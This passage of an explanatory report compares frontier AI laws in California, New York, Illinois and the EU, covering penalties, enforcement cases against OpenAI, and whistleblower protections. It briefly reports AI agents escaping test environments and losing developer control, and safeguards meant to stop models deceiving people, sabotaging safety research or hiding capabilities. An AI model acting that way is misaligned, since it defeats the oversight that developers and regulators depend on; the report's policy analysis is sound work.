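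The EU still treats the improved version as model A, so the developer has until August to comply with the AI Act. If the model escaped the developer's control in May and injured someone, the developer would have to report this to the three states within 72 hours or 15 days, but could argue that the AI Act did not yet require a report. The EU's definition of a reportable incident is generally broader than the states', but the states' duties begin earlier for older models.

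By August 2, the developer must bring model A into full compliance or consider withdrawing it. If model C has already replaced model A for most customers, withdrawing the two-year-old model may be cheaper than assessing it.

### The first official reports

Beginning January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents. Kilpatrick (2025) expects the office to publish these reports, which will combine information from different incidents and leave out names. The first should cover incidents the office reviewed in 2026.

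Cal OES's report on incidents may contain very little. The agency has already said that the Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident of the year, did not meet the reporting threshold. If developers reported only one or two others, the agency would find it difficult to describe them usefully without revealing which companies were involved. A report with no incidents could mean either that nothing serious happened or that the definition excludes most serious incidents.

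California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by the same date. In New York, DIGIT will do both jobs in one report, beginning on January 1, 2028. The report must cover incidents from the law's first year, relevant developments, and any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends. DIGIT can also include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could discuss near misses that developers did not have to report.

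Illinois must produce a similar report by January 1, 2029, two years after its incident duties begin. The word "by" makes this a firm deadline, whereas California and New York use "beginning", which leaves some room to argue that a report later in the first year is still on time.

### What will still differ in 2028

By January 1, 2028, all the main duties in the three state laws and the EU rules for general-purpose models will have begun. Illinois will require frameworks, as California and New York already do, and the EU's extension for older models will have ended five months earlier.

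The EU will still treat older models differently from California and New York. In the EU, a 2024 model still on the market will need the same documentation and risk assessment as a new one, and its provider will have to publish a summary of its training content. In the two states, the same model will need a transparency report only if its developer substantially modifies it. Developers will gradually retire these models, but people may use open-weight versions for many years.

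Illinois's law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first published audit summaries may not appear until 2029.

Start dates will also continue to vary by company, because the heavier state duties begin only in the year after a developer's revenue passes $500 million. The EU's duties don't depend on revenue.

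## What does a breach cost, and how have developers complied so far?

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million in California, $3 million in New York and $600 million in the EU. No developer appears to have paid any of these penalties by early December 2026. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, but the first page of the complaint cites two older laws, not SB 53.

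### The maximum for a $20 billion company

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalises a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes.

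In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for one violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $600 million |
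| Share of yearly revenue | 0.005% | 0.005%, then 0.015% | 3% |
| Time the company takes to earn it | 26 minutes | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes | 11 days |

The company would have to commit 600 violations in California, or 201 in New York, before its maximum penalty there matched a single EU fine.

Neither state law defines "violation," so it is uncertain how violations would be counted. A developer that publishes no framework for 100 days might have committed one violation or 100. New York sets a separate daily fine for failing to file an ownership statement, which suggests that legislators would have written the larger penalty to count days too if they had intended that.

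Suppose the company conceals an incident, lies about it in public and ignores a safeguard in its framework. If each is one violation, the maximum penalty is $3 million in California and $7 million in New York ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other two). Both states could sue, for a total of up to $10 million.

California's bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million per violation until September 2025, when legislators cut the maximum to $1 million, one of several concessions listed in the California Assembly's analysis. The first version of New York's law also allowed penalties ten times as high as the current ones. Even the old amounts would have been small for a company of this size.

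A $1 million penalty is unlikely to persuade such a company to delay a release. A court ruling that it lied about catastrophic risk could cost it far more in lost customers and investors, though nobody can reliably estimate that loss. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter by itself. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate and take into account a provider's commitments under the Code of Practice, so a first fine could be far below $600 million.

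### Who can punish a smaller developer?

A smaller developer that hides a critical safety incident faces no civil penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large frontier developers.

Under California's unfair competition law, the Attorney General could still seek a court order and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That amount is trivial for one missing report, but courts have some freedom in how they count violations. If each of 10,000 customers who received a misleading statement counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $25 million. The developer would object that legislators deliberately spared smaller companies from penalties. A court order to file the missing report seems more likely than a large penalty.

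New York's Attorney General also has wider powers over privacy, hacking, fraud and other illegal conduct, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a report by the news site Fingerlakes1.com. These include enforcing the SHIELD Act, which requires companies to take reasonable steps to protect data. These powers would help against a small developer with careless security, but they are less suited to a late incident report.

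The EU has no such gap. A start-up with a systemic-risk model and no sales could in principle face a €15 million fine, which might bankrupt it.

### Getting information out of a company

The European Commission can fine a provider up to the same 3% maximum for refusing the Commission's demands for documents or access to models, or for giving misleading answers.

California's Attorney General, who is investigating OpenAI, served the company with a subpoena at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. To get more, a state has to ask a court to compel the company. In the EU, a company that did the same could be fined for the poor answers alone, though it could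 challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

Companies that haven't signed the Code can expect more of these requests, according to Commission guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research group METR. A company such as Meta has to explain how its own measures satisfy the AI Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. The AI Office may also ask it for more information and model access, because the office will know less about how the company works.

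### One framework for several laws

Most of the largest developers had published safety policies before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Twenty companies had voluntarily promised to publish one, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so little more than half had done so.

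All of those five companies except Meta signed the Code's safety chapter, so four now have to write frameworks for both California and the AI Office.

A developer can probably use one document for both the Code and California's SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. METR based its August 2025 version mainly on the Code. In November, after California enacted SB 53, METR added the state's requirements and marked which passages came from which source. The new version has a section on reporting risks from internal use, which matches the summaries California requires, but its basic structure still comes from the Code. A developer that already meets the Code therefore seems to have fairly little to add for California. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either, and doesn't claim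 that following it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

Using one public document for both the EU and the states has a legal drawback. Suppose a company publishes its whole EU framework, including a promise to test for election manipulation, as its frontier AI framework. If it skips those tests, California's Attorney General could try to penalise it for breaking its framework, even though SB 53 never required the promise. The company would reply that a framework under SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risk, and it might well win. It could avoid this dispute by keeping a full version for the AI Office and publishing a narrower one for the states.

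The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. This is plausible for testing and security, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it has little reason to guard the weights more carefully for one state.

Disclosure is different because a company can easily report to one authority and not another. For example, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, while Cal OES took the view that California's law didn't require a report.

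OpenAI (2025) asked California in an August letter to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the Code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. California's legislators adopted only a version of the federal option, which lets the state recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. A developer that has signed the Code must still produce a separate framework and reports for California.

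### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its risk levels and safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

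OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it published with the model. According to that clarification, the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

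The Midas Project replied that OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on indirect tests, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

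A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant on the day of the release. If OpenAI's reading is correct, there was no violation. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but the clause on following a framework contains no such exception. An honest misreading could therefore still be a violation, though the penalty should presumably be small.

More precise wording would have made the dispute easier to settle. In METR's template, a model reaches a cyber risk level when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities. An outsider could test a model against the eight-hour threshold, so a company's lawyers might prefer not to publish one like it.

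Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the current one and is honest about it. In February, the Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation, and no action over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have become public since.

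### California's suit against OpenAI

After the agent incidents of 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta brought a much larger case, suing OpenAI on November 16. His team had already been "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

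OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The company said it had cooperated with the Attorney General and would continue to. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's first page cites the unfair competition law and the law on public nuisance. SB 53 could still be relevant, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, and a company that broke its own published framework would have breached SB 53. But the older laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. Under the older laws, the state also doesn't have to prove that the Hugging Face breach was a critical safety incident, which would be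 awkward after Cal OES said that it wasn't reportable.

Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and no realistic plan to prevent further harm. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to halt further development.

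Only the Attorney General can collect penalties under SB 53. Private groups can sue under the unfair competition law, but they must normally show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which may be hard for an advocacy group. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry's work when the legislature chose to regulate it through disclosure.

### Preparations in New York and Brussels

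New York's Attorney General has created a unit called ASSET (AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency) to enforce the RAISE Act from January. Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also help enforce laws on chatbots and suicide, chatbot features that could harm children, and AI-generated intimate images. It will therefore have to divide its attention between the RAISE Act and harms that produce many more complaints.

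California's Attorney General has also announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The office will need staff who can interpret test results if it wants to check whether a company ran the tests in its framework.

In the EU, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Opening an investigation doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach. Both cases concern agents that got out of test environments, so the companies are likely to argue that the AI Act doesn't cover research and testing. The first major EU decision might then concern what the Act covers rather than the quality of a company's safety framework.

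### Whistleblowers

Outsiders can discover some breaches by comparing a company's published documents. The Midas Project, for example, relied only on OpenAI's framework and safety report. But outsiders have nothing to compare if a company quietly skips a test. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

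California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues, provided they have reasonable cause to believe those concerns. Developers must give these employees clear notice of their rights. Large developers must also send monthly updates on their investigation to anyone who reports a concern through their anonymous internal channel.

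Kodama and Chen point out that California's general labour law protects every employee who reports a suspected violation of any law. It would therefore protect a salesperson who reported that the company had broken its framework. SB 53's whistleblower rules matter most when a danger is serious but nobody has broken a law.

Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections in the September 2025 amendments, although AI labs often use outside specialists to test models.

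The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, but New York's general labour law protects employees and some independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to the public. New York's whistleblower protections are therefore closer to California's than they appear from the AI laws alone. In September, New York's Attorney General urged AI workers to use the office's online portal, which accepts anonymous complaints.

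| Worker | Protection in AI law | General protection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher employed in San Francisco | SB 53 | California labour law |
| Contractor who tests models in San Francisco | None in SB 53 | Doubtful |
| Safety researcher employed in Manhattan | None in the RAISE Act | New York labour law |
| Engineer with a contract under French law | AI Act, since August 2026 | EU whistleblowing rules |

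The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblowing directive to breaches of the Act. Signatories to the Code also promise not to retaliate against people who inform authorities about systemic risks, and to remind workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year. The AI Office has an online tool for such reports. However, many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California under American contracts, and for them the signatories' promise is weaker than a right they could enforce in court.

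### Do the differences burden developers?

Opponents of state AI laws describe them as a patchwork that makes companies answer to many legislatures at once. Adam Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street, told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He argued that the usual defence of state lawmaking, that states can experiment separately, fails when one or two large states in effect set the rules for everyone, because companies have to comply with the most aggressive of them. *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, by Frazier and Thierer, names California, Colorado, Illinois and New York as states imposing costly rules on the rest of the country.

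According to *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), the Trump administration's March 2026 policy framework calls for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would override state laws, and officials have cited the RAISE Act as an example of the danger of such laws.

The number of AI bills is weak evidence of a burden, since most bills fail. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a database in which 219 of 1,065 AI bills, about 21%, became law in 2025. Only three states have passed frontier disclosure laws, and a large developer can write one framework and adapt it for all three.

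Thierer and the GW Regulatory Studies Center both describe companies following the strictest state's rules everywhere, but they disagree about whether this is a problem. Thierer objects that it lets California govern Texas, while those who see the laws converging say it gives the country a national standard without waiting for Congress. CSIS partly supports the second view. It found the same four measures for frontier developers recurring in American and international legislation, and noted that the bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did.

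Supporters of state action also say that the differences let legislators learn from one another. New York set a 72-hour reporting deadline, shorter than California's, and Illinois adopted it and added independent audits. In September 2026, California's governor ordered officials to speed up work on a system for independently auditing AI models, StateScoop reports. But states also copy weaker rules, as New York did when it replaced its stricter original text with California's wording.

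Companies that pay the full cost of compliance have a small amount of extra work. They have to track several deadlines, file in several places and accept that courts in different states may interpret the same sentence differently. This is a minor burden for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and smaller developers are exempt from most of it. The argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens developers would be stronger if ten more states passed laws with their own definitions, or if New York used its rulemaking power to depart substantially from California's text.
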